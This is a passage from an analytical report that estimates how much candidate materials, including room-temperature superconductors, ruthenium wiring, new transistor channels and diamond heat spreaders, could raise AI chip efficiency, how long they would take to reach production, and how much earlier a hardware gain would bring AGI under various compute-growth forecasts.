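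A carbon ribbon less than a nanometre wide might eventually go further. Global Times' *Chinese scientists create ultra-narrow carbon material that conducts electricity efficiently* describes one that electrons cross almost without scattering. Its conductance is still at most about one quantum unit, so its resistance is at least about 12,900 ohms. Matching the example transistor's resistance would take about nine ribbons side by side (own arithmetic). The team grew the ribbons on silver and says the synthesis needs more work before anyone can use them in devices.

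### Insulators that store less charge

A better insulator between the wires would reduce switching energy by lowering their capacitance. An older study that Pan and Naeemi cite found that wires accounted for more than half of a microprocessor's switching power. If they account for 400 W of the example chip's 800 W of switching power, halving their capacitance would save 200 W and allow 1.25 times as much work per joule. Today's insulators have a dielectric constant of roughly 3, meaning that they give the wires about three times the capacitance a vacuum would. Even replacing them with empty space would therefore allow only about 1.36 times as much work per joule (own arithmetic).

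In August 2026, a team at the National University of Singapore published a promising candidate, an atomically thin film of disordered carbon. The university's materials institute, I-FIM, describes the film's dielectric constant as ultralow. The film also withstood strong electric fields and stopped copper from passing through. NUS (2026) therefore suggests that the film, which is still a laboratory material, could replace both the insulator and the barrier and leave room for wider copper wires.

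### Optical links and memory

Optical fibre carries fast signals much farther than copper. Most of the energy an optical link uses goes to the lasers and circuits at each end. Data centres already use many plug-in optical modules, and the newer approach is to put the optics in the same package as the chip. Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in 2025 and claimed they would be 3.5 times as power-efficient as plug-in modules.

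An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to other GPUs. At the earlier figure of 8 picojoules per bit, this takes 29 W, or 58 W if the data cross two links through a switch. Links that used no energy would therefore let the GPU do at most 1.09 times as much work per joule. Faster links could help more. If a training job spent 20% of its time waiting for data from other GPUs, doubling the speed of the links would make the job 1.11 times as fast, and eliminating the wait would make it 1.25 times as fast (own arithmetic).

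Better memory would help some workloads much more than others. Generating an answer for one user is memory-bound, so doubling the bandwidth would almost double an H100's speed, and in theory the gains could continue until the bandwidth was nearly 300 times as high. But in the large matrix multiplication on the B200, reads from stacked memory used only 3.8% of the energy, so even memory that used no energy would reduce the total by at most a factor of 1.04 (own arithmetic).

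New ways of joining chips may raise bandwidth sooner than a new storage material would. AZoBuild's *Imec and EV Group Demonstrate Wafer-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding* (2026) reports copper contacts 200 nanometres apart between two bonded wafers. Every chip position on the 300-millimetre wafer was aligned to within 40 nanometres. The 200-nanometre spacing allows 25 million contacts per square millimetre, compared with 1,600 at the 25-micrometre spacing of a silicon interposer (own arithmetic). The demonstration used test wafers with wiring but no working memory.

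Placing memory directly above the processor would also shorten the path data takes. In the H100 attention step described earlier, the on-chip network, the cache and control circuits used about 370 of 693 W. Removing all 370 W would allow 2.1 times as much work per joule (own arithmetic), though a real stack would still need some of those circuits.

Memory makers could also build more layers of cells on one chip if they had good transistors that don't need a silicon crystal underneath. Oxide semiconductors are one option. They leak very little current, so the cells would need refreshing less often. *Chungnam National University-led team develops faster, more stable semiconductor transistors* (Park, 2026) reports that adding aluminium to indium-gallium oxide produced much larger crystals and better transistors. New storage materials have a discouraging commercial record. Intel sold a memory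 called Optane that was denser than ordinary DRAM but slower, and discontinued it in 2022.

### Spreading heat with diamond

Stacking memory on a processor makes cooling harder, which is one reason for the interest in diamond. The best diamond conducts heat about 13 times as well as silicon and five times as well as copper. Manufacturers already use it in some lasers and radio amplifiers.

Diamond would mainly help with hot spots. If an H100 gave off its heat evenly, the temperature would drop by only about 3 °C across half a millimetre of silicon, so diamond would help little. A spot one millimetre across that gives off 4 W gets about 13 °C hotter than its surroundings on silicon and about 1 °C hotter on diamond (own calculation, assuming a thick slab).

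A cooler chip leaks less, but static power was only 18% of the H100's total, so eliminating it would increase computing per watt by a factor of only 1.22. Operators could instead use the better cooling to run the chip faster. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, doubling the power makes the clock only 1.26 times as fast, and each operation uses 1.59 times as much energy. If the voltage did not have to rise, the clock speed could double (own arithmetic). In a data centre with a fixed grid connection, the extra power would have to come from other chips, so using diamond this way could reduce the total computing.

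### How the candidates compare

A discovery that made fast 0.4 V transistors possible would probably do more for AI than superconducting wires, and better memory would do more for serving a few users at a time. The gains below are this report's estimates, in work per joule unless the table gives another measure. They can't simply be multiplied together, because several candidates save the same energy.

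| Candidate | Loss it reduces | Plausible gain | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium wires | Delay in the thinnest wires, and capacitance if wires become less tall | Up to 1.1–1.35× | Lines on 300 mm test wafers |
| Niobium phosphide | Resistance of conductors a few nanometres thick | Little in today's wires | Laboratory films |
| Carbon insulator | Wire capacitance | Up to 1.25× if capacitance halves | Laboratory films |
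| Two-dimensional or nanotube channels | Leakage, and switching energy at a lower voltage | About 1.5× at 0.6 V | Test wafers for two-dimensional materials, small processors for nanotubes |
| Tunnel transistors | Switching energy | Up to 2.5× at 0.4 V, probably with slower switching | Mostly simulations and single devices |
| Optical links | Energy and waiting time between chips | Up to 1.09×, or 1.1–1.25× in speed for the example job | In use between racks, newer inside packages |
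| Memory bonded to the processor | Waiting for data and the energy to move them | Up to 2.1× for one user's attention step, under 1.04× for large matrix multiplications | Bonded test wafers |
| Diamond heat spreaders | Hot spots and some leakage | Well under 1.22×, or a clock 1.26–2× as fast at twice the power | On sale for other devices |
| Superconducting wiring | Delay in long wires, repeaters and losses in the power supply | Up to 1.1–1.35× on the chip, or 1.3× across the whole power supply | No room-temperature material |
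| Superconducting logic | Energy to charge wires to most of a volt | A few times, possibly none | No room-temperature material, small circuits at 4 K |

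## From a laboratory sample to chips in volume

The highest critical temperature reported at normal pressure is 151 K, or −122 °C. That is about 150 degrees below room temperature and 250 below the critical temperature of 400 K that a superconductor in a working chip would probably need (own arithmetic). If someone found a suitable material tomorrow, past cases suggest it would take 5 to 20 years to be used in cables, 10 to 20 in chip wiring and 20 to 40 in logic.

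### How close the search has come

The record comes from Ching-Wu Chu and Liangzi Deng's group at the University of Houston. In *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) worked with a mercury-based copper oxide that had held the previous record, 133 K, since 1993. Pressure raises this material's critical temperature, to 164 K at 31 gigapascals (GPa), about 300,000 times atmospheric pressure. To keep some of that gain after removing the pressure, the group squeezed tiny crystals between two diamonds to 10–30 GPa, cooled them to 4.2 K and suddenly released the pressure, a method they call pressure quenching. Four of these quenches produced critical temperatures of 147, 147, 149 and 151 K. A quench at 77 K produced only 139 K.

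These figures mark the temperature at which the resistance starts to fall steeply on cooling, so they somewhat overstate the material's performance. In one of the 147 K cases, the resistance reached half its starting value only at 128 K. A magnetic test on a recovered sample found superconductivity in about 78% of its volume, so the effect is not confined to a few filaments. Superconductivity began at about 140 K in that test, compared with 133 K in a magnetic test of untreated crystals. The recovered sample had warmed up while the group removed it from the diamonds and may have lost part of its gain before the test.

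The improvement fades when a sample warms. One sample kept its improved state for at least three days at 77 K, with a slight loss, but another fell from 147 to 143 K after warming to room temperature. Digital Today's *ambient pressure superconductivity record broken after 33 years* reports that the improved state lasted about two weeks and that five samples showed the same result. The paper covers five samples, but the fifth behaved differently. Its resistance began to drop at 172 K, the drop disappeared on the next cooling, and the group has not managed to reproduce it. The word "appears" in Science News' headline *When the pressure's off, this superconductor appears to break records* seems right until another laboratory repeats the work.

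Room-temperature superconductivity may already exist under far higher pressure. In *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K in Ternary La-Sc-H System* (2025), Song, Ma and colleagues compressed an alloy of lanthanum and scandium with a hydrogen-rich compound to about 260 GPa and heated it with a laser. The resistance of the resulting hydride began to drop at 271 to 298 K, depending on the sample and the pressure, and reached zero in two of the pressure cells. A magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature by about 11 K, as expected for a superconductor. The samples were only 10 to 20 micrometres across, too small for the team to test whether they expelled a magnetic field. *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026) treats the discovery as established, but it is a theoretical paper and can't confirm the measurement.

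In a University of Houston press release, Chu says that other researchers have reached room-temperature superconductivity under pressure and that his method can keep such a state after the pressure is removed. So far he has shown this only for a copper oxide that is stable at normal pressure anyway. The hydride starts to break down below about 194 GPa, and Song and colleagues estimate that it loses about a tenth of its hydrogen as the pressure falls from 266 GPa to that point. A quench would have to trap the hydrogen as well as the electronic state, and nobody has done that with this compound.

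### Strong pairs that fall out of step

A superconductor needs its electrons to form pairs and the pairs to move in step, which is called phase coherence. A 2026 result in the journal Science suggests that copper oxides lose phase coherence before their electron pairs break up. Its preprint, *Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor* (Niu, Ortego Larrazabal and colleagues, 2024), describes the method. A small current fluctuates slightly because electric charge comes in discrete units, and it fluctuates more if those units are pairs of electrons. The team measured this noise at individual spots on a copper oxide while changing the voltage. The noise rose above the single-electron level at the energy of the pseudogap, a range of energies in which the material has unusually few electron states. A magnetic field brought the noise back down, as expected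 if pairs caused it.

At some spots the pairing energy was above 70 millielectronvolts. The standard formula for conventional superconductors gives a critical temperature of about 460 K for an energy gap of that size (own arithmetic), but the samples stopped superconducting at 58 to 91 K. Niu and colleagues conclude that phase coherence limits the critical temperature.

The team took all these measurements below 5 K, because the method loses sensitivity when the sample is warm. The Brighter Side of News' *Strong electron pairs offer new hope for room-temperature superconductivity* notes that they have not observed pairs at room temperature or found a way to keep the pairs in step. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, reports evidence that the pseudogap instead competes with superconductivity and may not help to produce it. Both findings can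 be true if the pseudogap has more than one cause, which Niu and colleagues allow. This helps researchers decide what to measure when designing a better material, but does not yet show them how to make one.

None of this shows when a room-temperature superconductor will be discovered. The record temperature for superconductivity at normal pressure rose from 23 to 133 K between 1986 and 1993, but by only 18 K in the next 33 years. Rohit Prasankumar of Intellectual Ventures, the main funder of the Houston work, told SciTechDaily that closing the remaining gap of about 140 °C will take a concerted effort by physicists, chemists and engineers. He and his colleagues have published six strategies for closing it, including pressure quenching.

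### The steps after a discovery

Other laboratories would first have to make the material. This took only weeks for LK-99, because the recipe needed little more than a furnace, but it would take longer for a material that needs diamonds and liquid helium. Dumé (2026) reports in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* that the Houston crystals were 50 to 80 micrometres across and that the team struggled to keep the electrical leads from breaking when the pressure dropped. Chemists would then need pure samples, because an impurity can imitate a superconductor, as copper sulphide did in LK-99, or hide how much current a real one can carry.

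A chipmaker needs the material as an even film across a silicon wafer 300 millimetres wide. Covering one wafer would take about 14 million crystals measuring 100 micrometres from corner to corner. Squeezing the whole wafer to 10 GPa would take a force of about 72,000 tonnes (own arithmetic), close to the limit of the world's largest forging presses, and the press would have to release the pressure suddenly at 4 K. A material that exists only after a pressure quench is therefore very unlikely to end up in chips. Growing the film on a crystal with slightly different atomic spacing can also strain the film, but usually by much less.

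Engineers would next have to cut the film into wires tens of nanometres wide without ruining the edges. This is harder in a superconductor with a short coherence length, which is roughly the size of an electron pair. The coherence length is about 40 nanometres in pure niobium, but Song and colleagues calculate only 1.7 to 1.9 nanometres for their hydride, and copper oxides have similar values. With pairs that small, damage a few atoms deep can stop superconductivity locally. A wire can still work after losing a thin surface layer, but the same damage could make a Josephson junction useless because the junction depends on the material within a nanometre or two of its barrier.

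The film also has to survive the rest of manufacturing. Chipmakers typically heat a wafer to around 400 °C while they build up its wiring. Niobium junctions can't withstand that heat, and the process Tolpygo describes at MIT Lincoln Laboratory deposits its insulation at only 150 °C. The quenched copper oxide begins to lose its gain above 200 K, or −73 °C. Deng and colleagues think that strain and defects hold the improved state in place and that heat lets them relax. A room-temperature material made this way would need defects that remain in place at several hundred degrees.

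The risk of contamination could keep a good material out of chip factories. Atoms of some metals drift through silicon and ruin transistors, so chipmakers are reluctant to expose their equipment to new elements. The record copper oxide contains mercury, barium, calcium and copper, all of which would worry them.

The next problem is yield, the share of chips that work. If each junction fails with probability *p*, a chip with *n* junctions works with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For half of all chips with a billion junctions to work, no more than about one junction in 1.4 billion can be faulty, unless the design includes spares (own arithmetic). Manufacturers approach such low failure rates by making wafers, finding out what went wrong and trying again, often for years.

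Chip designers would also need software that predicts how the new parts behave. For superconducting wires, they could adapt their existing programs by changing the resistance and inductance values. Superconducting logic needs different circuits and timing rules, and a new library of tested cells. Companies have little reason to pay for these before a factory can make the chips.

### How long earlier materials took

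The dates below are approximate. In particular, people can disagree about when research on copper wiring or gate insulators became serious.

| Technology | Discovery or start of serious work | First commercial use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape made from the 1987 copper oxide YBCO | 1987 | about 2007 | 20 years |
| Magnesium diboride wire | 2001 | about 2006 | 5 years |
| Copper wiring in chips | mid-1980s | 1998 | 10–15 years |
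| Hafnium-based gate insulators | mid-1990s | 2007 | 10–12 years |
| Graphene transistors for processors | 2004 | none by 2026 | over 20 years |
| Computers built from Josephson junctions | mid-1960s | none by 2026 | about 60 years |

YBCO was the first material found to superconduct in liquid nitrogen, and physicists around the world rushed to work on it. They soon found that current passes poorly between neighbouring crystals unless the crystals line up to within a few degrees. Engineers spent the 1990s learning to deposit YBCO on metal tape, over layers that align its crystals. The first cables made from this tape went into trial use about twenty years after YBCO's discovery. Large-scale production took another decade or more.

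Magnesium diboride has a lower critical temperature than YBCO but was far easier to turn into a product. It superconducts below 39 K, and current crosses easily between its crystals, so manufacturers could pack the powder into a metal tube and draw it into wire. About five years after its superconductivity was discovered, Italian companies had built an MRI magnet from it.

Copper wiring is the closest precedent for superconducting wires in a chip. Engineers already knew that copper conducts better than aluminium, so they didn't have to discover a new material. But copper atoms spread into silicon, and there was no practical way to etch copper into fine lines. IBM and others developed barrier layers to contain the copper, and a process that cuts trenches in the insulation, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. IBM announced the technology in 1997 and sold the first chips with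 it the following year. Other chipmakers followed within a few years, because resistance was slowing their chips too.

Hafnium-based insulators succeeded for a similar reason. The silicon dioxide under a transistor's gate had become so thin that current leaked through it. A hafnium-based layer can be thicker and still control the transistor just as well, but it worked badly with the usual gate material, so chipmakers had to replace that too. Intel sold the first processors with both changes in 2007. In each of these successes, the new material was already familiar and the old one was reaching its limits. A room-temperature superconductor would be unfamiliar, and the existing material is probably not near its limits for most of the wires in a chip.

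Laboratory experiments since 2004 have shown that electrons move very quickly through graphene, and companies now use it in coatings, composites and heat spreaders. Processors still do not use it because ordinary graphene has no energy gap, so a graphene transistor does not turn off properly. Better manufacturing could not fix this. A new superconductor might have a comparable flaw that its discoverers would consider minor.

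### Sixty years of superconducting logic

IBM began working on Josephson junctions as computer switches in the mid-1960s. By around 1980 it had more than a hundred people on the project, with some funding from the US government. In 1983 the company cancelled its effort to build a computer. Its early junctions used lead alloys, which tended to fail after repeated cooling and warming, and the fast memory chip proved especially difficult. The circuits also had to reset after every operation, which limited their clock speed. Ordinary transistors kept improving, and the advantage that would remain by the time IBM could finish a machine no longer seemed to justify the cost.

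In the same year, researchers at Bell Labs published a way to make sturdier junctions from niobium and aluminium oxide, which most superconducting circuits still use. Faster logic based on single flux quanta followed in the mid-1980s. So two of IBM's main technical problems had solutions within a few years, but by then silicon was further ahead.

In a 2016 survey, Tolpygo counted the junctions in working superconducting circuits from the previous 25 years. He found that the largest number had doubled every 4.5 years, while transistor counts doubled every 18 months. The largest flux-quantum circuits had about 100,000 junctions, and common CMOS chips had more than 10 billion transistors. Even if CMOS had stopped improving that day and junction counts had doubled every year, superconducting circuits would have needed over 16.5 years to catch up. At the rate he measured, they would have needed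 about 75 years (own arithmetic).

Tolpygo also recalled an earlier forecast of circuits with a million junctions by 2005, ten million by 2008 and a superconducting supercomputer by 2011. People in the field blamed such failures on a lack of money and design software. Tolpygo thought these problems would be easy to fix if they were the real causes, so he looked for physical limits on circuit density instead.

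A US government programme of the time required the number of junctions to double every year, which would have produced circuits with about 100 million junctions by 2026. The largest shift registers have around 800,000 junctions, which implies a doubling about every 3.3 years. That is a little faster than before, but shift registers are simple test circuits, and the AI chip SUSHI is no larger than the biggest circuits of 2016. An H100 has about 100,000 times as many transistors as the largest shift register has junctions (own arithmetic).

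The need for cooling was only one of the obstacles in these sixty years. A room-temperature superconductor would remove it, but engineers would have to start again with an unfamiliar material after decades of practice with niobium.

### What AI could speed up

Computers already help to find superconductors. The compound that Song and colleagues made was predicted by a program that searches for stable arrangements of atoms and calculates their properties. The 2024 prediction gave 296 K at 250 GPa, close to the measured 298 K at 260 GPa. An earlier hydride, made of calcium and hydrogen, was predicted in 2012 and synthesized ten years later. The physical work was still slow. About ten attempts at 200 to 250 GPa failed to produce the new compound before Song's team raised the pressure.

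Machine learning allows much larger searches of this kind, because a trained model can estimate in seconds what a full calculation takes hours or days to produce. ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026) reports that AI helped researchers discover two new superconductors. Neither works at room temperature, so "huge boost" looks premature. Deng told Dumé that his group would like to use AI to identify other materials suitable for quenching.

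The searches work best on conventional superconductors, in which crystal vibrations bind electrons into pairs, because physicists can calculate their critical temperatures fairly well. But conventional superconductors may be the wrong place to look. In 2025 a group that included Miguel Marques of Ruhr University Bochum examined calculations for more than 20,000 metals and concluded that conventional superconductivity at room temperature and normal pressure was extremely unlikely, although no law of physics forbids it. The compounds with the highest predicted critical temperatures also tended to be the least stable. This argument does not apply to copper oxides, but physicists have no agreed theory of them, so a program can calculate much less and has to learn from limited, untidy experimental records. An AI system that helped find such a theory would probably contribute more than one that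 screened another million crystals.

Automated laboratories could speed up the next step. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mix and heat powders and software interprets the results, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that none of the compounds was new, partly because the software had misread the X-ray patterns. An automated laboratory would need much better purity checks before anyone could trust its claim of room-temperature superconductivity. Investors have still backed Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded and which launched in 2025 with $300 million. Its goals include better superconductors.

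After the discovery, AI could write design software, simulate circuits and find patterns in failed wafers, but it could speed up this work more than manufacturing. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory. If a manufacturer needed 30 rounds of improvement, each based on finished chips from the last, the rounds would take seven and a half years (own arithmetic). Engineers shorten this by testing simpler structures and running several experiments at once, and better predictions would reduce the number of rounds. But a common reliability test keeps chips under stress for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, and a new factory usually takes several years to build.

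Amdahl's law applies to developing a material as well as to chips. Suppose a material would take 15 years to reach the market, with 6 years spent on analysis and design and 9 on making samples, testing them and building equipment. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the total would fall to 9.6 years, making the whole process 1.56 times as fast (own arithmetic). A larger gain would require faster physical work, for instance by using many more robots and test lines. Chipmakers could buy those, but they would probably wait for evidence that the material was worth the expense.

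### Separate waits for cables, wiring and logic

The estimates below cover the time from when several laboratories have confirmed a material that works at normal pressure and about 400 K to when AI companies can buy useful quantities of products made from it. They are based on only a few precedents. The third column divides the second by 1.56, the figure from the example, which generously assumes that AI would help every product equally.

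| Product | Wait suggested by precedent | Wait with AI help as in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cables and busbars | 5–20 years | 3–13 years |
| Wiring in chips and packages | 10–20 years | 6–13 years |
| Superconducting logic | 20–40 years, possibly never | 13–26 years, possibly never |

Cables come first because they can be thick, run cooler than a chip and don't have to be made in a chip factory. The lower figure assumes a material as easy to draw into wire as magnesium diboride, and the upper figure assumes a brittle material with YBCO's crystal problem. Price could delay cables further, since data centres can already buy superconducting tape but mostly choose copper.

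The range for chip wiring is based on how long copper and hafnium took to reach production, with extra years at the upper end because the compound would be unfamiliar. Wires in the package around a chip could arrive a few years before those inside it, because they are wider and manufacturers can add them after the hottest steps. Even 20 years would be too short if the material contains an element that chipmakers refuse to handle, or if its critical current density drops sharply in thin films.

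Logic has the longest range because it needs everything that wiring needs, plus billions of nearly identical junctions, a new way of designing circuits, and compatible memory. It also has to beat transistors that keep improving during its development, and IBM's project lost because of such improvements. The 20-year figure assumes that the new material forms good junctions from the start and that a large company funds the whole effort without waiting for customers. The first assumption is less plausible than the second for a material with a coherence length of 2 nanometres.

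## How many years a gain in computing would save

If every AI chip suddenly did twice as much work for the same money and electricity, AGI would arrive about five months sooner on current trends, assuming compute is the bottleneck. The saving is small because AI companies already increase their training compute (the total number of operations used to train a model) about fivefold every year. The saving would be larger if that growth slowed, and zero if AGI came before the new chips.

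### What an energy saving is worth

A company that can't get more electricity can increase its computing almost in proportion to any gain in energy efficiency. If new hardware halves the energy the whole data centre uses per operation, the same grid connection supports twice as many operations.

A company that is short of money gains much less. *Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership* (Michael and Cottier, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. It puts the total at $8.5 billion a year when the construction cost is spread over the life of the buildings and equipment. The table breaks down this total. The share for servers is Epoch AI's figure, and we calculated the others from its inputs.

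| Part of a one-gigawatt AI data centre | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Servers, including their chips | 60% |
| Network between servers | about 8% |
| Building, with its power and cooling equipment | about 21% |
| Electricity | about 7% |
| Staff, maintenance and other running costs | about 4% |

Suppose the new hardware costs no more than the old and halves the energy per operation. Halving the electricity bill saves 3.5% of the total cost, so the same budget buys only 1.04 times as much computing. If a building with half the power capacity also costs half as much, the factor rises to 1.16. A company limited by power can double its computing, but it has to buy twice as many servers, which raises its yearly cost from $8.5 billion to about $14 billion (own arithmetic).

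The full factor also requires energy savings outside the accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at peak load draws 2.44 watts for every watt its GPUs use, because of other processors, network equipment, cooling and conversion losses. If only the GPUs became twice as efficient and the other computing equipment still used the same energy per operation, the site could do 1.4 times as much computing on the same power (own arithmetic).

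When chips or memory are scarce, saving energy does not produce more of them. Memory made up 63% of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The chips that do the arithmetic accounted for only 13%. If memory makers can't increase production, a better material for wires or logic helps only by making each accelerator faster.

Cooling is a small cost too. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates by the brokerage Bernstein that cooling equipment makes up about 4% of the up-front cost, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%. A data centre that needed no cooling, which people hoped for in 2023, would therefore be only slightly cheaper to build.

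Long queues for grid connections suggest that power is often the limit on AI computing in 2026. The Information reports long waits for gas turbines, and delays in installing water cooling and getting new chips to run. Money seems less urgent. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Epoch AI found that investment by five large cloud companies was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. By the time a new material reached data centres, the shortage could easily be of something other than power.

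### From compute to time

If AGI needs a fixed amount of training compute, and the largest training runs grow *g*-fold a year, compute after *t* years is *C*₀*gᵗ*. Hardware that is *k* times as good multiplies this by *k*, so companies reach the required amount earlier by

ln *k* / ln *g* years

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts *g* at 5 for leading language models since 2020. At that rate, a twofold gain saves 0.43 years, a fourfold gain 0.86 years and a tenfold gain 1.43 years. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for *g* is 4 to 6, so a fourfold gain would save between 0.77 and 1 year (own arithmetic).

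Chips improve much more slowly than training compute grows. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the annual growth in training compute, so most of that growth comes from spending more on hardware. A discovery that doubled performance per dollar would equal 1.7 years of ordinary chip progress, but companies double training compute every five months.

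Better algorithms and training data also let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Forecasters multiply training compute by this gain to get effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A twofold hardware gain then saves only 0.26 years, a fourfold gain 0.51 and a tenfold gain 0.85.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 (own arithmetic). *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates about threefold, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines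 many tests of AI ability into one scale and gets higher but broadly consistent estimates.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times between 6 and 8 months. One of them is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold, and that better data may explain most of the progress.

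At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the minimum compute needed to match an already achieved capability may fall 60-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold hardware gain would save only about four months (own arithmetic). But catching up is probably easier than reaching a new level, because followers can learn from the leader's methods and outputs.

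Dividing by the combined growth rate of compute and algorithms probably understates the years saved, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than a quarter of the research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which better hardware would also make cheaper.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this link into a model. It uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. OpenAI's time horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, and the model makes growth in the time horizon proportional to growth in compute. If algorithms depend on compute in this way, the saving from a fourfold gain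 eventually returns to 0.86 years, from 0.51 (own arithmetic). The correlation is weak evidence that compute caused the growth, since many other things at OpenAI grew over those years. A reasonable range for a fourfold gain on current trends is therefore six to ten months.

### If growth slows

A hardware gain saves more time when compute grows slowly, because companies would otherwise take longer to reach the same amount of compute. There is good reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading developers should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, though companies could respond by adding chips faster.

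Leading companies have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the top company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027, with 2.25-fold from growth in the world's total compute and 1.5-fold from the company's rising share. That share can't rise forever, and Epoch AI expects that growth at the top companies could soon depend more directly on total chip production. It also notes that investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 6-fold in 2023.

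The table gives the years saved at different growth rates. The figures in brackets assume that algorithms also improve threefold a year, whatever happens to compute (own arithmetic).

| Yearly growth of training compute | Possible cause | 1.3× gain | 2× gain | 4× gain | 10× gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Trend since 2020 | 0.16 (0.10) | 0.43 (0.26) | 0.86 (0.51) | 1.43 (0.85) |
| 3.6× | Training runs stop getting longer | 0.20 (0.11) | 0.54 (0.29) | 1.08 (0.58) | 1.80 (0.97) |
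| 2.5× | Companies grow only as fast as chip sales | 0.29 (0.13) | 0.76 (0.34) | 1.51 (0.69) | 2.51 (1.14) |
| 1.49× | Budgets stop growing and only chips improve | 0.66 (0.18) | 1.74 (0.46) | 3.48 (0.93) | 5.77 (1.54) |

In the last row, a fourfold gain would save between 11 months and three and a half years. Algorithms would probably also improve more slowly if experiments became scarce, so the actual saving should lie between the two figures.

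### One-time gains and faster growth

Superconducting wires would provide a one-time gain, because their resistance would already be zero and couldn't fall further. Suppose instead that a technology kept improving faster than silicon, raising the yearly growth in chip performance per dollar from 1.49-fold to 2-fold. If spending grew as before, training compute would grow 6.7-fold a year instead of 5-fold, and each remaining year of waiting would shrink to about ten months.

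The faster growth would save about half a year if AGI was three years away when that growth began, and a year and a half if AGI was ten years away. It would save more time than a one-time fourfold gain only if AGI was at least five and a half years away (own arithmetic, excluding algorithmic progress). Superconducting logic could in principle produce this kind of growth, but junction counts have grown more slowly than transistor counts for decades.

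Even a one-time gain would arrive gradually as companies replaced their chips. While yearly sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If sales grew only 1.49-fold a year, that share would be a third (own arithmetic). Slower growth would make a gain more valuable but also slow its spread.

### What forecasting models do with better hardware

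Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Its median date was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). A similar model from Epoch AI multiplies the money spent on a training run by the operations each dollar buys, which gives physical FLOP. It then adjusts for better algorithms to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with the amount a transformative AI would need.

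Such a model would represent a new material as a change in the number of operations per dollar. The model has no separate limit on electricity, so halving the energy per operation would raise that number by 4% to 16%, based on the cost shares above. The same energy saving would be worth far more to a company waiting for a grid connection.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model also lets AI speed up the research that produces better chips and software. Readers discussing it on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten (2023), cite a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP for human-level AI. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap between the two is 8.3 powers of ten, and a fourfold hardware gain would close 0.6 of them, or 7% (own arithmetic). Better algorithms also shrink the gap every year.

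AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s once updated for the actual growth of compute and algorithms. *GATE* (2025) adds a link from economic growth back to AI investment, and predicts AGI in 2034 with its median settings. In a model with that link, a hardware gain could save more time than the formula suggests, because AI that became useful sooner would attract investment sooner.

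The AI Futures Model forecasts AGI without using the brain as a guide to the compute required. Its original version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute at which AI could take over all of a company's coding. It then simulated how automated coding and research would speed up progress. In most of its simulations, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software. It does not model AI improving hardware research or chip production, which the AI Futures Project says take longer than software.

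In that model, a sudden hardware gain would allow larger training runs and more experiments. It might matter most near the end, because once AI systems do the research, a company has plenty of researchers but too little compute for their experiments.

The record of these models suggests that hardware is easier to predict than algorithmic progress. In replies to readers on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra's main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, on which only one study existed at the time, and that her other inputs were roughly correct. One reader objected that Cotra later shortened her forecast for about five other reasons. Either way, the possible error in estimating algorithmic progress is much larger than the gains discussed here. Over ten years, the difference between twofold and threefold yearly progress grows to a factor of 58 (own arithmetic).

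### Is compute what AGI lacks?

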